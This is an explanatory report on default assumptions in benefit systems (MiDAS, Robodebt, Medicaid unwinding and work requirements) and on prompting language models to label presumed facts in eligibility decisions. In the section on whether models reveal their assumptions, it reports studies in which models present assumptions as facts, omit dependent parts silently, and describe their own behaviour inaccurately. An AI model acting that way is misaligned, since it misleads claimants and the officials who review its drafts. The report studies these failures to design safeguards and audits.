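Very little of this ended in court. By December 2023, Michigan had charged 162 people, won 90 convictions and recovered more than $90 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023). The state also told many people who had done nothing wrong to repay benefits. It then worked with the Labor Department to waive more than half a billion dollars of these overpayments, according to a letter from the agency's director to the state auditor (Dale, 2023).

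So the presumption helped claimants when they applied but could hurt them later. A person who has already spent the money on rent can be worse off when the agency demands it back than if the agency had asked her a question at the start.

Self-certification also suggests that a calculation can go wrong if it treats the share of ineligible applicants as fixed. Once people learn that nobody checks their statements, those willing to lie have more reason to apply, and the share rises. An agency that measured a 3 percent failure rate while it required documents could not assume that the rate would stay the same after it stopped requiring them.

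### Medicaid renewed some people from data and dropped others over a form

States normally review each Medicaid enrollee's eligibility once a year. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money if they kept nearly everyone enrolled. Enrollment in Medicaid and the related children's program grew from 71 million to 94 million. In April 2023, states began removing people again, a process known as the unwinding.

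A state first had to try to confirm eligibility from information it already held, such as income reported to the food assistance program. If that was enough, it renewed coverage without contacting the person, and otherwise it sent a form. People who didn't return the form in time lost their coverage, and the state recorded a *procedural* disenrollment, meaning it never determined whether they qualified.

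States completed 89 million eligibility reviews between March 2023 and September 2024, according to *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, a 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office. They renewed coverage for about 62 million people, using existing data for more than 60 percent of them. They disenrolled 26.8 million, about 70 percent for procedural reasons, so nearly 19 million people lost coverage without being found ineligible.

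The state lacked up-to-date information from enrollees in both groups. Those with a usable record elsewhere in government stayed insured without doing anything, while those without one had to reply or lose their coverage. For many people, the outcome depended on how easily the state could find them in a database, which is not a condition of Medicaid eligibility.

States used existing data for anywhere from 7 percent to almost 100 percent of their renewals. Five of the six states with the lowest disenrollment rates made more than 65 percent of their renewals this way, perhaps because people can't lose coverage for failing to return a form the state never sends. But states also had different eligibility rules, and some changed the default in other ways. Disenrollment rates ranged from 8 percent in Maine, which paused procedural disenrollments for a year, to 53 percent in Montana.

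With federal approval, 38 states could also renew coverage for a person whose older records showed little or no income if a search found nothing more recent. This let them presume that someone who had been poor still was. The presumption was at least based on evidence about the individual, unlike the Colorado prompt's presumption that claimants could work. GAO does not report how often the states' presumption was wrong.

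### How many of them still qualified?

Nobody knows how many people who lost Medicaid for procedural reasons were still eligible, because states closed their cases without deciding eligibility, as *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal* notes. The statistics count these cases the same way, whatever the reason the renewal wasn't completed. Some enrollees never received the form or didn't understand it. Others returned it but lost coverage because their cases closed automatically before staff had processed it. Still others knew they no longer qualified and didn't reply, according to *Understanding Medicaid Procedural Disenrollment Rates* from KFF, a health policy research organization.

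Several less direct measures suggest that many were eligible:

- Federal officials found that about 14 percent of people who lost full coverage between April and December 2023 were back by March 2024.
- In a KFF survey reported in ABC 17 News' *20 million people lost their Medicaid coverage in the last year*, about half of those disenrolled had regained Medicaid, and seven in ten had been uninsured at some point.
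- Nearly one in seven low-income people on Medicare, the program for older and disabled Americans, lost all Medicaid coverage for at least a month, and most of them did not get it back during the study period.

The gap between 14 percent and about half is hard to explain. One figure comes from enrollment records and the other from interviews, and they may not cover the same people or the same months. Neither measures wrongful disenrollment directly. Someone who re-enrolls might have become eligible again after losing a job, and someone who doesn't might still qualify but have given up.

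The figure for people on Medicare is the most informative. *Medicaid unwinding's effects on dual-eligible individuals, mapped*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Health Policy Innovation, explains that many of these people live on fixed incomes that are unlikely to rise above the limit. A lost form is therefore a more likely reason for losing coverage than a change in circumstances, and a missing reply from this group is poor evidence that they no longer qualify.

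### What states must do when data matching finds nothing

Under a new rule, states will soon face the same choice about a much less stable fact. A 2025 law requires certain Medicaid applicants and enrollees aged 19 to 64 to work, study at least half-time or do community service, in most cases for 80 hours a month. They can also qualify with an income of at least $580 a month, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2026), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. The rule generally applies from January 2027 in the 40 states that have expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults, the District of Columbia and a few other states with similar programs. It mainly affects a group of about 20 million people.

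States hold good records of wages but few of volunteering, and almost none of unpaid care for a parent. CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) therefore lays down at length what a state must do when its data are silent:

1. The state checks whether the person belongs to an excluded group, such as parents of young children or people who are medically frail.
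2. It searches the records available to it for every other way of satisfying the rule, including payroll data, school enrollment and the past year's medical claims. If somebody qualified last time through a job that no longer appears in the wage data, the state has to look for the alternatives before it contacts her.
3. If it still cannot confirm that she complies, it sends a notice that explains what she can show and how. She has 30 calendar days from receipt to answer, and someone already enrolled keeps her coverage in the meantime.
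4. Without a satisfactory answer, the state considers whether she qualifies for Medicaid on another basis. If she doesn't, it must deny the application or end her coverage, with written reasons and the right to a hearing.

The law calls the document in step 3 a "notice of noncompliance", but CMS explains that it works like a request for information and does not mean the state has found anyone noncompliant. The procedure is a deferring default for about a month and an adverse one after that. It protects people better than MiDAS did, because the state must search its own records first and the notice must tell people how to answer.

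The notice offers weaker protection in some states, where it will follow an unanswered renewal form and is mandatory only if work is the one thing left to confirm. Someone whose address is also in doubt is less protected, because they can lose coverage for not returning the form without ever getting the notice.

The state may also accept, without checking, an applicant's declaration on the application that she doesn't meet the rule. If she declares that she does and the data show nothing, the state must seek more information, and from January 2028 it must generally require documents where they are reasonably available. CMS accepts that some people, such as family caregivers, will have no documents, and requires states to take other information from them.

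Nebraska started its Medicaid work rules eight months early. Galewitz (2026), in *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, reports that data from the first months add to the concern that red tape will leave many people without coverage. One enrollee, a cancer patient, learned he had lost his coverage, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). The article also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the policy will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

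On November 13, 2026, CMS allowed the other states to delay enforcing the Medicaid work requirement. Until the end of June 2027, they may check whether people meet it without denying or ending anyone's coverage solely for failing it. States have until December 11 to decide whether to use the delay. It should keep many people insured who would otherwise have lost coverage because of trouble with the process, according to KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026).

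A state that takes the extra time could also estimate how many of the people its data cannot confirm do meet the rule, a number the unwinding never produced. Those people would still be enrolled, so the state could contact a random sample of them before anyone loses coverage over the rule.

### What made the difference

Whether an assumption went against claimants or in their favor mattered most for who bore the first loss. Claimants bore it under Robodebt and MiDAS, where errors became debts, and agencies bore it under self-certification, where errors became payments. The direction of the assumption also affected how errors were discovered. Tribunals and journalists learned of false debts from the people accused of owing them, while overpayments came to light mainly through audits and fraud investigations.

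An adverse default does less damage if the person can respond before it takes effect, and in these programs many people could not. A Robodebt letter could concern a payment from several years earlier, for which a casual worker might no longer have payslips. Michigan's notices were inadequate, and Medicaid forms went to old addresses. Thirty days to respond helps only people who receive the letter, open it, and can get proof from an employer in that time.

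Checking decisions worked only when it led to a change in the rule behind them. Australian tribunals checked individual debts for years while the scheme continued. Michigan's errors fell away when the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings and federal officials disallowed averaging. Both changes affected how the agency treated every file.

The four cases show how defaults can go wrong on a large scale, but not how often they do. A program usually attracts an inquiry because it has failed, and thousands of routine assumptions in other benefit systems may be working well. The cases were also not experiments. The direction of the assumption, the time people had to answer and the amount of checking varied together, so their effects can't be separated.

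### Where the comparison with language models fails

Afane and colleagues point out that early legal expert systems, which encoded statutes as decision trees, deferred rather than guessing when a required fact was missing. The designers of Robodebt and MiDAS had to choose an assumption and program it, but a language model can make one that nobody chose.

A fixed rule is also easier to trace. Averaging gives the same result for the same file every time, so once officials had disallowed it, Michigan could identify the fraud cases that depended on it. A model's answers are less consistent, even with a default written into the system prompt, so an auditor can infer much less about other cases from one wrongful denial.

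Unlike a formula that divides annual income by 26, a model can read a student's letter explaining that she worked only until July and disregard the average. This works only if the letter is in the file and the average is labelled as an average. If an earlier program has already entered "A$750 per fortnight" as her earnings, the model is likely to treat that figure as a stated fact.

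## How do wrong assumptions stay hidden, and how can a prompt expose them?

A wrong assumption can stay hidden because it looks the same in a file as an established fact. When a program writes "A$750 per fortnight" or "able to work", a reader can't tell from the words whether anybody established it. The assumption can also pass a test if whoever wrote the correct answers assumed the same thing, and it can remain in use for years if the people it affects have no reason to complain or don't know how.

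### Does the model reveal what it assumed?

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models each carry out 86 everyday tasks three times, in areas such as travel planning and personal finance. Another model then labeled how the models first dealt with a missing fact that could change the result. The five labels would look like this on the care worker's file.

| Label | What the model does about her ability to work |
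|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks what work she can do, and drafts nothing that depends on the answer |
| Proceeds and asks | Drafts an approval and asks at the same time |
| Flagged assumption | Drafts an approval that identifies her ability as assumed |
| Unflagged assumption | Drafts an approval that treats her ability as a fact |
| Omits the dependent part | Leaves the point out without asking or explaining |

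The larger GPT and Claude models tended to flag their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often didn't. Song and colleagues give the example of a user without a car who books a room based on a travel plan, then finds out that the plan assumed they would drive.

For 14 of the models, flagged assumptions made up 35.5 percent of the observed responses on average. The other 64.5 percent includes questions to the user, so it doesn't measure how often models hid assumptions. When the same models had to pick the option that best described their typical behavior, they chose flagged assumptions 62.1 percent of the time. A model's own account of how it handles missing information is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior. The labels are somewhat rough, since three human annotators all agreed on fewer than half of the labels in a sample.

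A model may also fail to mention an assumption that its instructions depend on. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to write prediction programs for child welfare, healthcare and job training. The child-welfare program had to estimate the risk that somebody would report a child to a hotline again if the agency did not investigate. Past records are misleading because the agency investigated about half of the children and offered their families services, which lowered the children's risk.

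One remedy is to learn only from children the agency didn't investigate. This works only if, among children with the same recorded details, the decision to investigate was unrelated to their risk. If hotline workers acted on worries they never wrote down, the estimates will be wrong.

One version of the request included an instruction to use this remedy but not the assumption behind it. Among responses that used a suitable method, only 2.4 percent of those from the older models and 21.1 percent of those from the newer ones named any assumption the method needs. Claude Opus 5.5 named such an assumption in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses but only 3 of 30 healthcare responses. When another version of the request included the assumption, every eligible response from the newer models named it.

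The result suggests that an operator who wants the output to state a presumption should call it a presumption in the prompt, although the task was writing a prediction program rather than deciding a claim, and the instructions were in the user's message rather than a system prompt. If a file doesn't show whether the claimant is able to work, the instruction "go straight to the reason for leaving" could have the same effect as "presume that the claimant is able to work", but it gives the model no assumption to report. However, a model that reports an assumption hasn't necessarily checked it, and Zhang and Coston gave credit for a mention alone.

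Asking the model afterward is unreliable too. Zhang and Coston asked six older models how confident they were that their choice of training records avoided the distortion. In 331 of 1,260 cases, a model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage, meaning that its program didn't try to avoid the distortion, but then reported a level of confidence when offered verbal options.

### Answer keys that share the assumption

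An agency would normally test a prompt on files with known answers. If the people who write those answers assume that claimants can work whenever a file doesn't say whether they can, the test cannot detect that the assumption is wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claimants, 960 have files that don't mention ability to work, and about ten of those 960 cannot work. Of the 960, 54 left their jobs because of an injury, including six of the ten who cannot work. Suppose that all 960 meet every other requirement and that asking claimants whether they can work always reveals the truth.

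| Instruction about ability to work | Wrong grants | Questions asked | Score if the answer key presumes ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume it unless the file states otherwise | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Presume it unless the file gives a reason for doubt | 4 | 54 | 94% |
| Never presume it | 0 | 960 | 0% |

The instruction that causes the most wrong payments gets a perfect score, and questions to the injured claimants count as 54 mistakes. Marking all 960 files "inconclusive" in the answer key would reverse the ranking. But like the Colorado key, that key would depend only on the text of the files and couldn't be used to count wrong payments either.

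Past decisions are a poor standard for checking answers for a similar reason. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues studied lawsuits over unpaid debts in California. If the person sued doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, which the court may grant only if the company's papers meet a list of requirements. In a random sample of 100 requests, the court had rejected none on the requirements the researchers reviewed, but the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

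The researchers had three law students label each case independently and used the majority view as the answer key. If they had used the court's decisions instead, a tool that caught all six defects would have been marked wrong on all six. Student labeling is slower, at about 14 minutes per case for each student, and still not perfect. The students agreed 85 percent of the time on whether the company had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time.

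### Who would complain?

Once a prompt is in use, the errors an agency learns about through appeals are a biased sample. Claimants have no reason to appeal a payment they shouldn't have received, and many people who wrongly lose money don't contest it either. Worledge and colleagues cite a finding that defendants respond in fewer than 9 percent of debt collection cases in California courts, even though losing can mean deductions from their wages. This suggests that people often don't respond even when they have a lot at stake, though it doesn't measure how often claimants appeal benefit decisions.

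Suppose an agency makes 100 wrong grants and 100 wrong denials. Twenty of the people wrongly denied appeal and win, and an employer's appeal exposes one of the wrong grants. The agency learns of 21 errors, 20 of them denials. It might conclude that its prompt is too strict and add more presumptions in favor of claimants, although its errors were evenly split. Successful appeals would then fall and the prompt would appear to have improved, even if the change caused more wrong grants than it prevented wrong denials.

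A presumption can also stop an agency from collecting the facts that would disprove it. In the child-welfare task, the agency's earlier choices had shaped the records the program had to learn from. Similarly, if a prompt presumes that claimants can work, fewer officials will ask whether they can, and fewer files will show that someone couldn't. Anyone who later reviewed those files would find little evidence against the presumption.

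### What do reviewers catch?

An official who reads every draft could catch a wrong assumption before it does harm. Two experiments measured how well people work with a model's suggestions, but neither included assumptions that the model had labeled.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. These caseworkers help people apply but don't decide claims. Some saw only the questions, while the rest also saw a chatbot's suggested answers. The researchers had chosen these suggestions in advance from language model output and controlled how many were wrong.

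Without suggestions, the caseworkers got 49 percent of the questions right. Those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96 percent of the time, scored 27 percentage points higher. But on the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38 percent right unaided, and seeing a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 points. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, although there were only four of these. Caseworkers also couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones, since their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

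The easy questions are the most relevant to a hidden assumption, because the gap in the care worker's file is easy to see, but a draft that describes her as able to work might keep an official from looking for it. Skilled professionals seem open to this influence too. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86 percent of choices.

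The wrong suggestions in the caseworker experiment were mistakes about food assistance questions, not guesses at missing facts, and none came with a warning. The experiment suggests that people are a weak safeguard against confident errors, but it can't show whether flagging an assumption would help. The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly, so a label that made officials doubt everything would lead them to reject more good advice.

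The court study tested a tool, the Default Assistant, that gives reviewers evidence they can check. It handles each of seven requirements in several steps. It retrieves pages from the case file, and a model (GPT-4.1) picks out quotations and tables that bear on the requirement. A program then searches for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model uses only what remains to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and the reviewer can click each citation to open the page.

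Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review cases with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.6 percent (4.9 percentage points) more accurate and 25.9 percent faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. On the requirement covering the last payment and the deadline for suing, accuracy was 88 percent with the assistant and 78 percent without it. The assistant alone scored 86 percent on that requirement, so the students weren't just copying it. Students with the assistant caught 95 percent of the defects that should have reduced the amount of a judgment, compared with 58 percent without it.

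These students had ten minutes per case, while the court's staff can have as little as four. The group with the assistant received recommendations and citations together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the citations contributed.

The Default Assistant had no category for presumed facts. If it found inadequate evidence, it recommended "Not Satisfied", which makes sense when a company has to prove its case before taking someone's money. Applied to the care worker, the same rule would be an adverse default. But requiring the model to support every "met" with a quotation from the file could still help expose presumptions. The model can't quote a fact that nobody recorded, so it would have to list a presumed fact under a different label.

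The experiment's software also used a presumptive default, marking unfinished requirements as satisfied if students ran out of time. Most requirements were in fact satisfied, so a student who never looked at one would usually get credit for it.

### A prompt that names its presumptions

The prompt below is for a state where staff confirm wages before payment and claimants report each week on their ability to work. It contains instructions and a list of permitted presumptions.

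> Give each requirement one of these statuses:
>
> - **Met:** evidence in the file shows the requirement holds. Quote the evidence and name the document.
> - **Not met:** evidence in the file shows the requirement fails. Quote the evidence and name the document. Missing information is not evidence of failure.
> - **Presumed:** the file contains no evidence either way, the requirement is on the list of permitted presumptions, and nothing in the file cancels the presumption. Copy the basis and the later check from the list.
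> - **Unknown:** none of the above applies, or the evidence conflicts. Write a question that would settle the point and name the person who can answer it.
>
> Treat averages, estimates and bare conclusions such as "misconduct" as unproved unless the file contains the facts behind them.
>
> Propose "ineligible" only if at least one requirement is not met. Otherwise, propose "inconclusive" if any requirement is unknown, "eligible, subject to checks" if any is presumed, and "eligible" if all are met. Never give a presumed fact, an unknown fact or a missing reply as a reason for denial.

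The agency's legal staff would replace the brackets in the list with exact references and delete any presumption they could find no authority for.

| Permitted presumption | Basis | What cancels it | Who checks it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant earned enough in the base period | [Office procedure on wage checks] | A wage record below the minimum, or a dispute about wages | Wage staff, before the first payment |
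| The employer did not dismiss the claimant for misconduct | [Statute, such as California's section 1256] | Written notice from the employer of facts that show misconduct | The official who signs, by confirming that the employer had a chance to reply |
| The claimant is able to work this week | [Written rule that permits this presumption] | Any mention of an injury, an illness, medical treatment or a resignation on health grounds | The official who signs, against the claimant's weekly report, before paying for that week |

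The last column matters even when a statute supplies the presumption. California's presumption about misconduct depends on the employer's silence, so someone should confirm that the agency's letter reached the employer.

The next table applies the prompt to the care worker and to a laid-off accountant. The accountant's file doesn't mention her wages or health.

| Requirement | Care worker | Accountant |
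|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Met, with a quotation from the wage record | Presumed, and wage staff will confirm |
| Reason for leaving | Met, because her employer agrees that she resigned over the injury | Met, because her employer confirms the layoff |
| Able to work this week | Unknown: "What work could you do this week, and on which days?" | Presumed, and the official will check her weekly report |
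| Proposed result | Inconclusive | Eligible, subject to checks |

A model that followed the Colorado prompt exactly would approve both claims, and its approvals would not have to show which claim was doubtful.

If the care worker never answers the question, the prompt leaves the next step to an official. The law may then require a refusal, because she has to show that she can work. Before refusing, the official can confirm that she received the question, and the notice can list the missing information.

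Ordinary code can enforce some of these rules. It can confirm that every quotation appears in the file, that every presumption is on the list and that the proposed result follows from the statuses. SPEC, the checklist method from the Colorado study, required a quotation for each satisfied item. But code can't check whether a quotation proves that the item is met. If a model marked ability to work as "met" and quoted "I have always been a hard worker", the code would accept it as long as the sentence appeared in the file.

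The agency would also have to test whether its model uses the statuses correctly. Song and colleagues instructed two Gemma models to silently leave out any part of an answer that depended on missing information. The larger model did this 11.6 percent of the time, up from 1.6 percent, and the smaller one stayed at 1.6 percent. When told to use emoji and ornamental symbols throughout their answers, both models complied more than 96 percent of the time. Few operators would want such silent omissions, but the contrast suggests that a model's format is easier to control than how it handles missing information. A form with a compulsory status field for each requirement may therefore work better than a general request to disclose assumptions.

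### Is the extra output worth it?

One objection is that this makes drafts longer and reviews slower. Adjudicators with a backlog might see the same two presumptions on most claims and soon stop reading them.

If staff took five seconds to read each presumption, two per claim would add less than three hours per 1,000 claims. At $40 an hour, the labels would pay for themselves if they prevented one $2,000 mistake in every 18,000 claims. In the experiments, extra material on the screen didn't slow people down overall. The caseworkers took about as long per question with suggestions as without (37 and 38 seconds), and the law students were faster when they had citations to consult. However, neither group had a list of presumptions to read.

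The worry that officials will ignore the labels is more serious. Gosciak and colleagues point out that evidence that warnings work is limited, and that warnings might reduce trust in correct suggestions. The best response is to attach an action to each label, so that the safeguard works even if nobody notices the label. For example, the case system could block the accountant's payment until wage staff confirm her earnings, then change the label from "presumed" to "met". The official who signs would see only the presumptions that are still unconfirmed.

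Some presumptions would have no later check to trigger, so displaying them on every draft would achieve little. The official could do nothing about them. The agency should instead ask for the missing fact on the application form, where adding a question is easy, or find a law that allows it to decide without that fact.

### Testing the presumption itself

To measure the effect of a presumption, which the Colorado study couldn't isolate, an agency needs two prompts that are identical except for that presumption. The test could work as follows:

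1. Collect closed claims in which investigators established whether the claimant could work. Keep their finding in a separate record that the model never sees.
2. Prepare two versions of each file, one that states the finding and one that omits it. Leave indirect clues, such as a back injury, in both.
3. Run every file several times with each prompt.
4. Compare the outputs with the investigators' findings, and count each kind of error separately.

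If the claimant meets every other requirement, the possible results are:

| Output | Can work, and the file states it | Cannot work, and the file states it | Can work, but the file is silent | Cannot work, but the file is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | Correct | Wrong grant | Right result without evidence | Wrong grant |
| Ineligible | Wrong denial | Correct | Wrong denial | Right result without evidence |
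| Inconclusive | Over-deferral | Over-deferral | A question that doesn't change the result | A question that prevents an error |

A single accuracy score would hide the differences between these cells. In the silent files, the tester should also count how often the model marks ability to work as "met". Each such mark is a presumption reported as a finding, which the four statuses should prevent.

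The number of wrong grants in such a test also depends on how many hidden failures the tester includes. If half of the files that don't mention ability to work belonged to people who can't work, a model that always presumed ability would be wrong on half of those files. With the agency's real claimants, it might be wrong on 1 percent. The test measures how often a model presumes ability, and the agency needs separate data on how often that presumption is false.

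The two can then be combined. Suppose a model grants 90 percent of silent files that don't mention an injury and 30 percent of those that do. Of the 1,000 claimants in the earlier example, about four in the first group and six in the second cannot work. If the model can't tell these ten from others in their group, it will wrongly pay about five of them.

### Auditing live decisions

Claimants, forms and models change after a test, so the agency also needs to audit decisions while the prompt is in use. It should choose claims at random from all grants, denials and deferrals, whether or not anybody has complained. An auditor should establish the presumed fact independently, by contacting the claimant if necessary, before seeing the status the model gave it. Otherwise, a wrong status could mislead the auditor, just as the wrong suggestions misled the caseworkers.

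The sample has to be large enough to support a decision. In the earlier cost example, presuming was better than asking only if the chance of failure was below 3 percent. If auditors found two failures among 200 presumed facts, the observed rate would be 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.1 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). Four failures among 400 would give the same observed rate, but the upper limit would be about 2.3 percent, which is below the 3 percent threshold.

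An overall rate can also hide a group with a much higher one. A random sample of 400 from the 960 silent files would contain only about 23 of the injured claimants, too few for a reliable estimate. The agency should sample doubtful groups more heavily and correct for this when it calculates the overall rate. Audits may also uncover facts that should cancel the presumption but aren't on the list, such as an unexplained resignation from a physically demanding job.

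Unemployment agencies already have staff who do this kind of work. Under the federal quality control regulation, states run a program called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, in which investigators check random samples of payments and denials to establish whether each was correct. It is separate from the quarterly quality reviews, which score fact-finding and reasons. An agency could use its accuracy investigators' findings about ability to work to make a first estimate of how often claimants fail that requirement.

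That estimate could be too low for a presumption. The sampled payments have already passed the agency's existing checks, so they exclude failures that adjudicators caught in time, and a presumption might remove the check that caught them. The average also combines files that contain evidence of ability to work with files that don't. Investigators could separate the two groups by recording whether the original file mentioned ability to work and which status the model assigned. Only some of the sampled claims would include presumed facts, so a state might have to combine several quarters of results to get 400 claims that do.
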